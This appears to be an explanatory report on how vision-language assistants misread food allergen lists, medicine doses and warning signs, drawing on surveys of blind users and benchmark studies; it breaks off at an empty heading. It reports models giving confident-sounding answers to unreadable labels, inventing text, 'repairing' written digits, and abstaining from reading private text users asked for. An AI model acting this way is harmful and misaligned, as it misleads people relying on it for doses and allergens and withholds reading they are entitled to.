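# How Vision-Language Assistants Should Handle Allergen Labels, Medicine Doses and Warning Signs

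## Who relies on image-reading models for labels, and what a wrong reading costs

Vision-language models are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can do this, and so can phone apps for blind people, such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI. Their users photograph things they cannot read for themselves, including food packages, medicine labels and warning signs, and act on the answer.

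Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, quote one such user, who responded to a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. The respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." The respondent called this, luckily, an obvious error, and now checks such things with a human. The error was obvious because a tube doesn't hold tablets. If the answer had been to apply the cream twice a day when the correct dose was once a day, the respondent would have had no reason to doubt it.

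### The people who ask

Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, the foundation surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States who used AI at least occasionally. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 had neither. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, March 2026) reported the main results. In August, Hanuschock and Silverman published a closer analysis of 622 people who use AI to describe pictures or read text aloud: 290 blind or low-vision people, 168 sighted people with other disabilities, and 164 people with no disability.

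Reading text was the most common use among the 290 blind and low-vision users, at 93%, and 76% used the tools to find out details of an object, such as what is in a can. About half (51%) used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

Sixty-one of the 290, or 21%, said that the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% in each of the two sighted groups. Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations: blind users cannot check the answer against the picture, and some of them use the tools for riskier reading, such as medical and financial papers. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

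These are self-reports, and the question was broad. It covered any mistake that hurt people "or made their life harder", which could mean anything from a wasted afternoon to a wrong dose, and the published figures do not show how many of the 61 cases involved a label. The sample was also well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree. However, people can only report the mistakes they noticed. Disabled users rated AI picture descriptions as "mostly accurate" more often than nondisabled users did, but rated AI captions that way less often. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people catch captioning errors more easily than description errors. The 21% is therefore best read as the share of users who remember a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder, not as an injury rate or an error rate.

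A smaller survey asked more directly about labels. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) asked 86 blind and low-vision US adults who regularly use AI image descriptions when they would use AI alone and when they would ask a sighted person. Of these, 69% would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a food label, compared with 45% for a medicine label and 37% for checking allergens. Several of the tools carry warnings against using them for medicine labels. More than half of the respondents rarely or never asked a sighted person to verify information they got from AI about a product.

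The same people leaned towards human help when safety mattered most (53%) and towards AI when privacy mattered most (56%). Medicine labels raise both concerns, which may be why so many respondents use AI to read them anyway.

In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model for two weeks in late 2024. Participants used it to identify medicines, confirm doses, check allergens and find out what signs said while on the move. The researchers had told them not to rely on the AI alone for critical decisions.

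For migrants and travellers, the obstacle is language. Ekoh, Guruge and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphones as a gateway to independence and adaptation*, interviewed 102 older Mandarin speakers in seven Canadian cities, many of whom used their phones' live translation to understand forms and medical instructions. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, 14 of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers used machine translation to read text that was not in their preferred language. One of them uses a second phone to photograph the first phone's screen and translate the text. Some of these tools are plain translation apps with no vision-language model inside, but people who use them because they cannot read the original are likewise unable to check the result against it.

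People who struggle with small print may also rely on these models. WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) reports that at least 2.2 billion people have impaired near or distance vision. About 826 million of them have unaddressed near vision loss from presbyopia, the fading of close focus with age. In a Bahraini study of people with type 2 diabetes, *Assessment of nutritional literacy and its association with glycemic control and obesity*, 77% named small type on food packages as a barrier to finding nutritional information. These figures don't show how many people use an AI model to read the packet, but the foundation's survey suggests that some do, since 60% of its sighted users of AI descriptions read text with them. A sighted person can often check the answer by finding their glasses, if they think to.

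### What the text contains

A model can misread most of the words on a package without consequence. A critical field is a part of the label where one error can cause harm, and each kind of text has its own critical fields.

| Text | Critical field | Example | Wrong reading | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food package | Ingredient | wheat flour, sugar, whey powder | wheat flour, sugar | Someone with a milk allergy eats it |
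| Food package | Precautionary statement | may contain peanuts | no peanuts | Someone with a peanut allergy takes a risk unknowingly |
| Medicine | Drug name | hydralazine | hydroxyzine | An antihistamine in place of a blood pressure drug, or the reverse |
| Medicine | Strength | 100 mg tablets | 200 mg tablets | Half the intended dose |
| Medicine | Unit | 50 micrograms | 50 milligrams | A thousandfold error |
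| Medicine | Frequency | every 12 hours | every 2 hours | Six times the daily dose |
| Medicine | Route | ear drops | eye drops | Injury to the eye |
| Sign | Negation | not drinking water | drinking water | The user drinks it |
| Sign | Hazard | live cables | cables | The user touches them |

A food label can mention an allergen in the ingredients list, in a separate "contains" statement, or in a precautionary statement such as "may contain". European law (Regulation 1169/2011) requires manufacturers to declare the main allergens they use as ingredients. But no law governs or requires precautionary statements, according to *Traveling to the UK With Food Allergies*, a guide for visitors, though most large food companies and supermarkets print them. A packet without a "may contain" line may therefore carry traces of nuts, and an answer of "no nuts" would go beyond what the label states.

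Some errors about allergens are much more harmful than others. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, one respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches reported that an AI tool identified canned pears as canned peaches. That mistake would waste a tin of pears, but identifying peaches as pears could have left him needing treatment. The most important error here is therefore a missed allergen, meaning one that is on the package but that the answer leaves out or denies.

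Allergic reactions can be severe. In an Australian survey of 543 people with food allergies or their carers, reported by Traveltalk, 35% had had a reaction while travelling, and 42% of those went to hospital. These figures are evidence only of severity, because Allergy & Anaphylaxis Australia's *Food Allergy Week* (2025) reports that 69% of the reactions happened when eating out, where there is usually no packet to read.

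A medicine label fits more critical fields into less space. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006) reproduces a real prescription for a baby with anaemia: "Fer-Gen-Sol iron, 15 mg per 0.6 ml, 1.2 ml daily". It has a product name, a strength (15 mg of iron per 0.6 ml of liquid), a dose (1.2 ml, or 30 mg of iron) and a frequency. Many labels add a route, such as by mouth or on the skin. The three numbers are close together and two share a unit, so a reader could swap 0.6 and 1.2, which would halve the dose. Losing the decimal point in 1.2 would multiply the dose by ten. Either wrong version would still look like an ordinary prescription to someone who has not seen the right one.

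A standard label layout helps less than one might hope. Becker, Kashy and colleagues (2023) point out in *A novel strategy to optimize critical information on over the counter labels* that US regulators have fixed the content and format of over-the-counter medicine labels for decades, yet consumers still often decide on part of the information. People abroad can't even rely on knowing where to look, because the place, length and content of medicine warnings differ by country, as *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* notes in its review of the field.

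Warning signs are shorter than allergen or medicine labels. A typical sign has a hazard word ("danger", "warning", "caution"), the name of the hazard, and an instruction, which is often a prohibition. There is little other text to help someone notice a misreading, and people act on signs within seconds, without consulting an expert first. Misreading a sign can also cause harm that isn't physical. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), an interview study with 26 blind people, mentions the worry about mislabelled bathroom signs in unfamiliar buildings.

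### How sure is the answer?

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the text in an image into machine-readable characters. A dedicated OCR program does only that. A vision-language model can do it too, but it combines the image with the user's question and passes both through a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that this makes the model better at cluttered scenes and odd angles, and that it can take follow-up questions. Combining the image and question also means that a user who asks "can I eat this?" may get a conclusion without the words it is based on.

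A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 meant to show how likely a reading is to be correct. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten readings scored 0.9 are correct. Even then, one in ten of those readings is wrong, an error rate that may be acceptable for a soup's flavour but is too high for the label on a baby's iron drops.

Users seldom learn how confident the model is in its reading. A model can write "Take 200 mg" whether its confidence is 0.55 or 0.99. *Misfitting With AI* noted in 2024 that commercial AI tools for blind people did not offer confidence ratings.

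An assistant can convey doubt about a reading in two ways. It can hedge, which means telling the user that the reading may be wrong, and ideally which part and why ("the strength looks like 200 mg, but glare covers the first digit"). It can also abstain, which means withholding a reading because it is too doubtful. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app abstained on some requests to read text, mostly because the model treated the content as private. When the text was unreadable, the app still tended to give a confident-sounding answer. Someone holding a medicine bottle needs nearly the opposite, an app that reads private text but abstains when the label is unreadable.

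### Three ways to go wrong

Wrong text means that the answer contains words or figures that differ from those on the package. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg as an example of a subtle dose error. An extreme form is invented text, which does not appear in the image at all. The four chewable tablets look like a case of this, but the survey has only the respondent's account and no photograph, so the model may have read another package in the frame.

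Two respondents to Garg and colleagues needed knowledge from outside the answer to catch such errors. One became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to run out, and rang the pharmacy. The other noticed the name of a medicine they had never been given.

Missing text is harder to notice because everything in the answer may be true. Respondents to the same survey said the error they met most often was an accurate description that lacked critical information, ahead of wrong or made-up descriptions. Researchers' scoring can also hide omissions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues label an answer "partially correct" if it leaves something out but contains nothing false, and at one point they add these answers to the correct ones. That is reasonable for a restaurant menu, but under the same rule, an answer that lists the milk and soy in a biscuit and omits the peanuts would count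 as partially correct.

The last failure happens after the reading, when someone draws the wrong conclusion from accurate text. The iron prescription is an example from long before AI models read labels. The baby's parents spoke only Spanish, and neither the clinic nor the pharmacy provided an interpreter. The pharmacist tried to show them the dose with the dropper, and they nodded. The label on the bottle was correct, but it was in English. At home they gave her a household tablespoon, about 15 ml, which is 12.5 times the prescribed dose. She vomited twice within 15 minutes and spent the night in hospital, then went home with no apparent lasting harm. The number 15 was on the prescription, in milligrams, but Flores does not say whether it led the parents to use a tablespoon.

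A translation might well have prevented this overdose, but an accurate transcription in English would not have. A vision-language model can also draw the wrong conclusion from text it has read correctly. For instance, it might read every character on a packet correctly, find no "may contain" line, and declare the food safe for someone with a nut allergy. A confidence score for the transcription would rightly be high, because the error is in the step from the text to the advice.

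## How a photographed label is misread

Someone photographs the wraparound label on a round pharmacy bottle and asks a vision-language model what dose to take. The camera captures only part of the label, software may shrink the picture, an encoder turns it into numbers, and a language model writes the reply. Each step before the reply loses detail, and the language model can fill the gaps with something plausible.

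### From the bottle to visual tokens

A photo of a cylindrical bottle shows slightly less than half of its circumference, or about 47% if the bottle is 4 cm wide and the lens is 20 cm from its centre. Letters look narrower towards the edges of the view, shrinking to half their width at 60 degrees from the middle, so only about a third of the label is comfortable to read. No later step can recover the text on the far side. Glare can hide a digit, blur can make a 3 look like an 8, and a blind photographer may cut off a line without knowing it.

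An app can miss tilted text that is clearly visible in a photograph. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) traced 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions through a phone app that ran an OCR program and then a very small language model. The app found none of the 45 handwritten medicine entries, and 43 of them never reached the language model in readable form. Much of the loss came from a step that cut an upright rectangle around each line. When the handwriting sloped, the OCR program read the cut-out as blank. After Jayaraman tilted the rectangles to match the lines and switched to a larger vision-language model, the app found 20 of the 45. The test used one person's handwriting and one phone, so the counts are weak evidence about other apps.

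Some models accept a photograph at full size, and others shrink it first. Suppose the letters on a label are 40 pixels high in the photograph and a decimal point is 5 pixels wide. Shrinking the picture fourfold leaves 10-pixel letters, which are still legible, and a point about one pixel wide, which can fade into the background. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of detail. After images were shrunk from 512 to 64 pixels a side, neither people nor any of six recent models could read words drawn in thin outline. Small print is also harder for models to read even when the image isn't shrunk. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave 18 models knowledge questions as typed text and as pictures of text. Accuracy averaged about 15 points lower on the pictures, though larger fonts nearly closed the gap.

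The encoder then divides the image into small square patches and converts them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process. A decimal point shares a token with whatever surrounds it. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using fewer tokens in DeepSeek-OCR, a model that can vary how many it uses to represent a page. On ordinary English text, its precision was 88% in the mode with the fewest tokens and 98% in the largest mode they tested. On random letters, precision in the same two modes was 20% and 62%. The loss of visual detail was much larger than the ten-point gap on ordinary text suggests, because the model could guess most of the missing words.

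### Writing the answer

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, set out how most current models produce their text. The language model receives the visual tokens V and the tokens of the user's question T. For each position i in the answer, it gives every possible next token y a probability:

p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The probability that a vision-language model assigns to each next word depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. After "take one tablet twice a", the word "day" is almost certain, whether or not the photograph shows it. This expectation of which words usually come next is called the language prior, and it can override what the image shows.

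A simplified calculation shows how a model's prior can lead it to misread a dose. Suppose a medicine comes in 100 mg and 200 mg tablets, and 100 mg is nine times as common in the text the model learned from. The bottle says 200 mg, but glare covers part of the first digit, and the visible part fits a 2 three times as well as a 1. Multiplying the prior by the evidence gives odds of 9 × 1 to 1 × 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of 100 mg. A model that combined them this way would give the wrong strength a 75% probability.

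If the bottle had been labelled 100 mg, with equally good evidence for the 1, the odds would have been 27 to 1 in favour of the right answer. An assistant is therefore far more likely to misread a rare dose as a common one than the reverse. With a sharp photograph, the evidence might favour the 2 by 1,000 to 1, and the prior would hardly matter.

Relying on what labels usually say is sensible on average, since most labels carry common doses. The resulting errors affect people whose label is unusual and whose photograph is poor. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, notes that using context helps on clean pages but may become a liability on degraded ones. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes the same overreliance when text is blurred, partly covered or low in contrast.

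### Overriding text that is clear

There is good evidence that a sharp photograph doesn't solve the whole problem, although it would if models behaved like the reader in that calculation.

Liu and colleagues edited photographs of signs so that "PULL" became "PULLa" and "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL". Models still answered with the original words. The researchers call this semantic hallucination, meaning an answer that makes sense as language but doesn't match the picture. They then built a test of 1,730 samples from public image collections, choosing text that a model can't guess from meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare terms. People scored 96.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong text. GPT-4o scored 45.3, and the best unmodified open model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 48.3. These models are now old, and some of the images were hard to read for other reasons, such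 as low contrast. The results may still matter for medicine labels, because a strength on a pill bottle is close to an isolated number.

A language model processes its input in successive layers. The researchers also found that the layers that paid more attention to the part of the image containing the text were less biased towards the wrong answer. Mixing information from the best of these layers into the final one raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 53.8, but most of the gap between its score and people's remained.

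A much newer test is closer to the task of reading doses. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, assembled false equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits were on the page. One reads 37 × 9 = 533, when the true product is 333. They asked models to transcribe the equations and counted how often a model "repaired" one by replacing the written digit with the one that made the equation true. A model that reads poorly will sometimes do this by accident, so they compared the count with the number they would expect from how often each model ordinarily confuses one digit with another.

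Nine of ten open models made clearly more repairs than their confusions could explain, typically about ten times as many. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs where the researchers expected 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 where they expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 where they expected 2.9, which is too few to be conclusive. Repairs are uncommon. They made up 3.4% of GPT-6 Luna's readings of false equations, 1.2% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and between 0.9% and 8.0% of the open models'.

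A model can have the right digit available and still write another one because the surrounding numbers make the other one more likely. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that about half of the open models' repairs (218 of 431) fell on digits that the same model had read correctly three times out of three when the operator and equals sign were missing. Unclear handwriting is unlikely to explain those repairs, so they differ from the sensible weighing of evidence in the tablet example. When the researchers asked for the digit first and the whole equation second, some models gave the written digit and then, in the same reply, put the "correct" one in the equation. When given the false equations as typed text, the models copied them almost perfectly.

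The study tested arithmetic, so applying it to medicine is an inference. A drug's name on a label could work like "37 × 9", making the usual strength the expected continuation once the model has written the name. The effect would probably be weaker, because a multiplication has one right answer while a drug often comes in several strengths.

A similar pattern appears outside arithmetic, in handwritten documents. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten pages, some of them medical records. It counted an error as "prior-driven" if a separate language model assigned the wrong text a higher probability than the right text. Between 63% and 91% of each model's errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of people's. When people couldn't make something out, they tended to leave a partial transcription, while models wrote something fluent. The measure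 is rough because a common word may also look like the rare one it replaces. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama point out that the measure doesn't account for such visual confusions.

### What a dedicated OCR program does differently

A dedicated OCR program such as Tesseract works from the shapes of characters and makes little use of how likely a word is. On a smudged label, it might turn "200 mg" into "2O0 rng", with a letter O for a zero and "rn" for the m. The result looks wrong, and will probably sound wrong when a screen reader reads it aloud. A vision-language model is more likely to return a plausible dose, whether the correct "200 mg" or an incorrect "100 mg", so its mistakes are harder to notice.

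Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, using 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters, producing misspellings such as "prbolem", and asked 15 systems to copy the pages. Tesseract and another OCR program, docTR, never restored the correct spelling of a scrambled English word. GPT-5.4-mini miscopied only 3.4% of these words, but 24% of those errors were restored spellings. The share was 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for OCR. Gemini-3-Flash restored none, so vision-language models don't inevitably correct misspellings when copying.

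The study also found that altering some words caused errors in others. Qwen3-VL-4B miscopied 0.4% of words on clean pages but 2.9% of the untouched words on pages with scrambled ones. When the researchers asked this model for one highlighted word they had altered, it sometimes answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" where the original word was "Leonardo". A smudged ingredient could likewise be misread as the flavour named in large letters beside it. Lee and colleagues did not alter numbers or words of fewer than four letters, so the study has no direct evidence about "200", "mcg" or "not". Among the words they did alter, Qwen3-VL-4B restored up to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

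OCR programs aren't always the safer choice. On unaltered Korean pages, Tesseract had a word error rate of 40% and Gemini-3-Flash 5%. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two OCR programs on old Greek and Arabic books. It found that overall accuracy didn't separate the two kinds of system, but that the models' wrong words were more often real words. A plausible error doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because the models differed in how much their wrong words depended on it. In the study's Greek tests, olmOCR's fluent substitutions depended on the image less than its simple letter confusions did, while Qwen3-VL-8B's depended on it more.

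Gibberish also does little to reveal misread numbers, where errors matter most. "Nilk" is obviously not a word, but an OCR program that misreads 200 as 100 produces a number just as believable as a language model's. An OCR program's errors tend to follow the shapes of the digits, while a language model's also drift towards the expected number. In Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's test, four specialised handwriting recognisers corrected a false equation in only 3 of 1,600 readings.

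### Text that people can read and models cannot

The errors described so far come from models relying too much on their knowledge of language. Models can also fail to make out the text itself, even when a passer-by would find it easy to read.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, made two sets of altered text. For one, they cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together. For the other, they split 100 eight-letter English words in half and overlaid the halves, one in red and one in green, so that "hard" and "ware" occupied the same space. Ten people read all of it. Telling the models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, how the images were made helped them only a little.

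İncidelen and colleagues ran a comparable test on 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each of their 300 images lays a phrase in thin outline over another in soft shading, such as "SORRY ROBOT" over "HAPPY HUMAN". Most models read the outlined phrase nearly as well as people do, but almost never read the shaded one. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models and a broader set of 3,613 images, which includes partly covered lettering and mirrored text as well as hidden animals and abstract portraits.

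| Test | What people and models had to read | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visible Yet Unreadable* | Cut and recombined Chinese idioms | 100% | 5% |
| *Visible Yet Unreadable* | Overlaid halves of English words | 100% | 20% |
| İncidelen and colleagues | Shaded phrase behind an outlined one | 96% | 1% |
| Pu and colleagues | Partly covered, mirrored or hidden text and figures | 66% | 30% |

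Nobody prints medicine labels like this, so the percentages are not error rates for labels. They still matter because packages do carry overlapping text, such as a date stamped across an ingredients list, a pharmacy sticker over the manufacturer's print, or lettering on clear plastic over other lettering. The model may misread a label that a sighted helper finds perfectly readable.

The shaded phrases also led some models to invent text. When İncidelen and colleagues told the models that each image contained two phrases and instructed them not to guess, GPT-5.6 Luna and the two Gemini models usually returned two, but the second was nearly always wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always returned only one. A user who asks "what does the warning under the dose say?" also implies that a warning exists, and the model might invent one if the photograph shows none.

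### How critical fields go wrong

**A lost decimal point.** A system can misread 0.5 mg as 5 mg by missing the decimal point, which is the smallest mark on the label and the first to disappear when the image shrinks. The zero before the point is a safeguard, because "05 mg" looks odd. An OCR program that misses the point will probably return "05 mg", but a language model may change this to "5 mg" and hide the error. If the label omits the zero and says ".5 mg", either system can return "5 mg" with no sign that a point is missing.

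The abbreviations for micrograms (mcg) and milligrams (mg) differ by one letter. Because mg is more familiar on medicine labels, an assistant is more likely to misread mcg as mg than the reverse, which overstates the dose. This error won't change how much someone takes if they have been told to take one tablet, but it is more dangerous when they have to work out an amount, for instance by comparing the label with a doctor's instructions.

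An assistant can misread the strength of a medicine. If it reads 200 mg tablets as 100 mg, someone prescribed 200 mg will take two and get twice the dose.

A model can read every digit correctly and still attach a number to the wrong medicine. To prevent invented numbers, Jayaraman's first app replaced the language model's frequency and duration with figures that the OCR program had found within 50 characters of the drug's name. On prescriptions with several lines, this rule could take figures from a neighbouring line. It caused seven of the eight dosing errors on medicines that the app had named correctly.

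Leaving out "not" can reverse a label's meaning. "Not suitable for people with a milk allergy" becomes "suitable for people with a milk allergy", and "Do not take with alcohol" becomes "Take with alcohol" if "do" is dropped too. The shortened text is still grammatical, so nothing in the wording shows that a word is missing. This can happen as easily in a summary as in a transcription.

If an assistant misreads "may contain nuts" as "contains nuts", an allergic person might skip a snack they would have decided to risk. The reverse error is more dangerous, because someone who accepts the chance of traces could eat a product made with nuts. Both versions mention nuts, so a check that only looks for the allergen's name would miss either error.

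**A photo can cut off an ingredient at the edge.** If the visible part of a list ends with "sugar, palm oil, w", the next ingredient might be "water" or "whey powder", and only whey powder is a risk to someone with a milk allergy. *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (2026) asked models to restore covered text. In one example, from a diagram about training AI models, the hidden words were "Length Normalization". GPT-5.2 answered "Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with QLoRA", which fits the topic but is wrong. The models were asked to guess, which a person asking about a food packet has not done, but the example shows that a plausible completion is weak evidence of what the hidden text says.

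### "I see no nuts"

A model can confirm that a label mentions peanuts from one legible "contains peanuts" in a photograph, since nothing else on the jar is likely to contradict it. To confirm that the label doesn't mention them, the model has to read all of it, because a line on the back, under the lid or beneath a price sticker could mention peanuts.

A model that never misreads a character can still miss an allergen warning because it is outside the photograph. If a jar's only mention of nuts is a short statement that is equally likely to be anywhere around the jar, and one photograph shows 47% of the circumference, the model will miss the statement 53% of the time. A second photograph from the other side can reduce that figure, but better OCR cannot.

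An assistant might naturally reply "I see no nuts" whether the photograph shows a full ingredients list that includes no nuts, only part of the list, or only the front of the packet. The reply is true in all three cases. A sighted user can glance at the packet to see which case applies, but a blind user hears the same words each time and may reasonably take them to mean that the food contains no nuts. Even when the full list is visible, the food may contain traces that the label doesn't mention.

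Fluent writing can make a partial list sound complete. A raw transcription that stops at "sugar, palm oil, w" at least shows that something is missing. If the model rewrites it as "The ingredients are wheat flour, sugar and palm oil", it drops the broken word and adds an "and" that signals the end of the list.

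## Measured error rates on medicines, food packages and signs

### Two weeks of everyday questions

The best evidence from everyday use is the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. Its 20 participants made 551 entries. For each entry, the participant took a photograph, GPT-4o described it in a sentence, and the participant could then ask questions about it. The researchers checked the model's output against the photographs.

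The descriptions were nearly always accurate. Each scored 3 if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.91, and about 92% scored 3. However, a one-sentence description seldom has to include a dose or a cooking time, so "a white bottle of tablets" would score 3 without giving the dose.

Participants asked for such details in their follow-up questions, and the model did much worse on these. They asked 156 questions about text that were answerable from the photographs. The model answered 54 of them (34.6%) wrongly or partly wrongly and abstained on 28 (17.9%), mostly over privacy. It answered 64 correctly or "partially correctly", so some of those replies left something out. The other ten questions got no relevant reply.

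Of the 118 replies that gave an answer, 54 (46%) contained false information, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This rate excludes abstentions because it measures how often people who receive an answer are given a wrong one.

The model was more accurate when it didn't have to read. It correctly answered 58% of questions that asked it to identify an object, 68% of those that asked it to confirm something, and 77% of those about colours and other visible features.

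The error rate for label reading could be higher or lower than 46%. It could be higher because the researchers left out 77 questions of all kinds that the photographs could not answer, for instance because of blur. The right reply to those is that the picture doesn't show the answer, but, as noted earlier, GPT-4o tended to guess at unreadable text. The rate could be lower because the 156 questions covered menus, letters, recipes and screens as well as labels. The researchers give no separate rate for medicines or allergens, but they list wrong medicine doses among the errors, along with wrong cooking times, portion sizes and addresses.

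Participants mostly trusted what they heard, giving 446 entries an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 entries (6%) got one of the two lowest ratings, typically because the participant could check the answer immediately. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app replied that no mould was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see some.

The 6% and the 46% are not directly comparable, because many of the rated entries involved no question about text. The cheese example still shows that high trust is poor evidence of accuracy, since the participant would have had no reason to give a low rating without the friend. Another participant gradually stopped double-checking after a run of accurate answers. This is reasonable if the next question resembles the earlier ones, but risky if those were about the colour of a shirt and the next is about a dose.

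### What a poor photograph costs

Garg and colleagues measured how much photograph quality affects the accuracy of captions. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, on 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety, such as "light red" for kidney beans. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand, because automatic scoring can pass a caption that sounds right but names the wrong variety.

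| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57% | 67% | 36% | 19% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
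| Any problem | 1,130 | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 misidentified 1.5% of products in good photographs and 25% in flawed ones. Nearly 60% of the flawed photographs had more than one problem.

Across all four models, blur cut the odds of a correct caption by an estimated 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. These are changes in odds, and the drops in accuracy are smaller. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1. Cutting those odds by 88% leaves about 6 to 1, or 85% accuracy.

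Rounded labels made no significant difference to product identification, which is surprising because one photograph shows so little of a bottle. In flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 77% of products with a rounded label and 74% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Rounding probably matters little because the brand and variety are in large letters on the front. Directions are harder to read, and one survey respondent complained that the tools would not read all the instructions on rounded bottles such as eye drops.

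Large panels of text, such as a nutrition table or the back of a box, cut the odds of a correct caption by 44%. In the raw figures, only Molmo's accuracy clearly fell, from 87% to 73% on good photographs. Molmo captioned a carton of O Organics almond milk as "Horizon Organic", apparently because it read the word "organics".

Some wrong captions described a completely different food, which can mislead someone with an allergy about the ingredients. Given a blurred can of kidney beans, Gemini named strawberries in syrup, Llama named tomato soup and Molmo named turkey chilli. The earlier example of canned pears identified as peaches is the same kind of error, but it comes from the survey, not the tested captions.

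Small camera movements could change the result. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photograph that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four identified it in a second photograph, which was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole letter.

These figures are too optimistic because the researchers kept only photographs in which people could identify the product, and many real photographs are worse. They cite an earlier analysis by Davis and colleagues, which found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

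The task was also easier than reading a label. The researchers wanted to score ingredients lists and expiry dates too, but the photographs didn't show enough to do so reliably. GPT-4.1's 98% therefore means that it can usually tell someone which tin they are holding if the photograph is good, not that it can read 98% of ingredients lists.

### Two more tests on blind people's pictures

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It includes twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though not every model was tested on every task. On questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, accuracy ranged from 40% to 76%. The two best models had learned from training examples in the same collection, which probably raised their scores. The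 best of the others scored 65%.

The researchers then translated 500 of the questions into 34 languages and kept the photographs the same. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 45%. In one example, a model gave a book's title when asked in English but replied "cannot be answered" to the same question in Greek. Misreading explains only part of the drop, because models often replied in English to questions in other languages, though such replies are of little use to someone who doesn't read English.

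The result that matters most for labels comes from 882 questions that researchers wrote about 98 videos filmed by blind people. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the video. For example, when asked what was written on a parcel, a model answered "Amazon", although the video didn't show enough to tell. On these unanswerable questions, the seven models that could take video scored between 8 and 18 out of 100, compared with 56 to 78 on questions about the colour, shape or number of objects.

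A person who photographs the front of a packet and asks which allergens it contains doesn't realize that the photo lacks this information. If these models treated such photos as they treated the videos, their answers would usually list some allergens or state that there were none. The study tested only models small enough to run on modest hardware and no commercial ones, so larger models may do better.

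In a student project at the University of Delaware, *Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, Mills compared vision-language models with dedicated OCR programs on VizWiz photographs that contain text. GPT-5 Mini and the small open model Qwen2-VL did significantly better than Apple's OCR software and Tesseract, though the published abstract gives no figures. Mills counted a reply as correct if it contained the right text anywhere. This rule is fair to models that answer in full sentences, but it would pass "100 mg or possibly 200 mg" whichever of those strengths was on the box. The comparison is a reason to expect more usable text from a vision-language model than from an OCR program when the photograph is poor, but it doesn't establish which makes fewer dangerous errors.

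### Ingredients and nutrients

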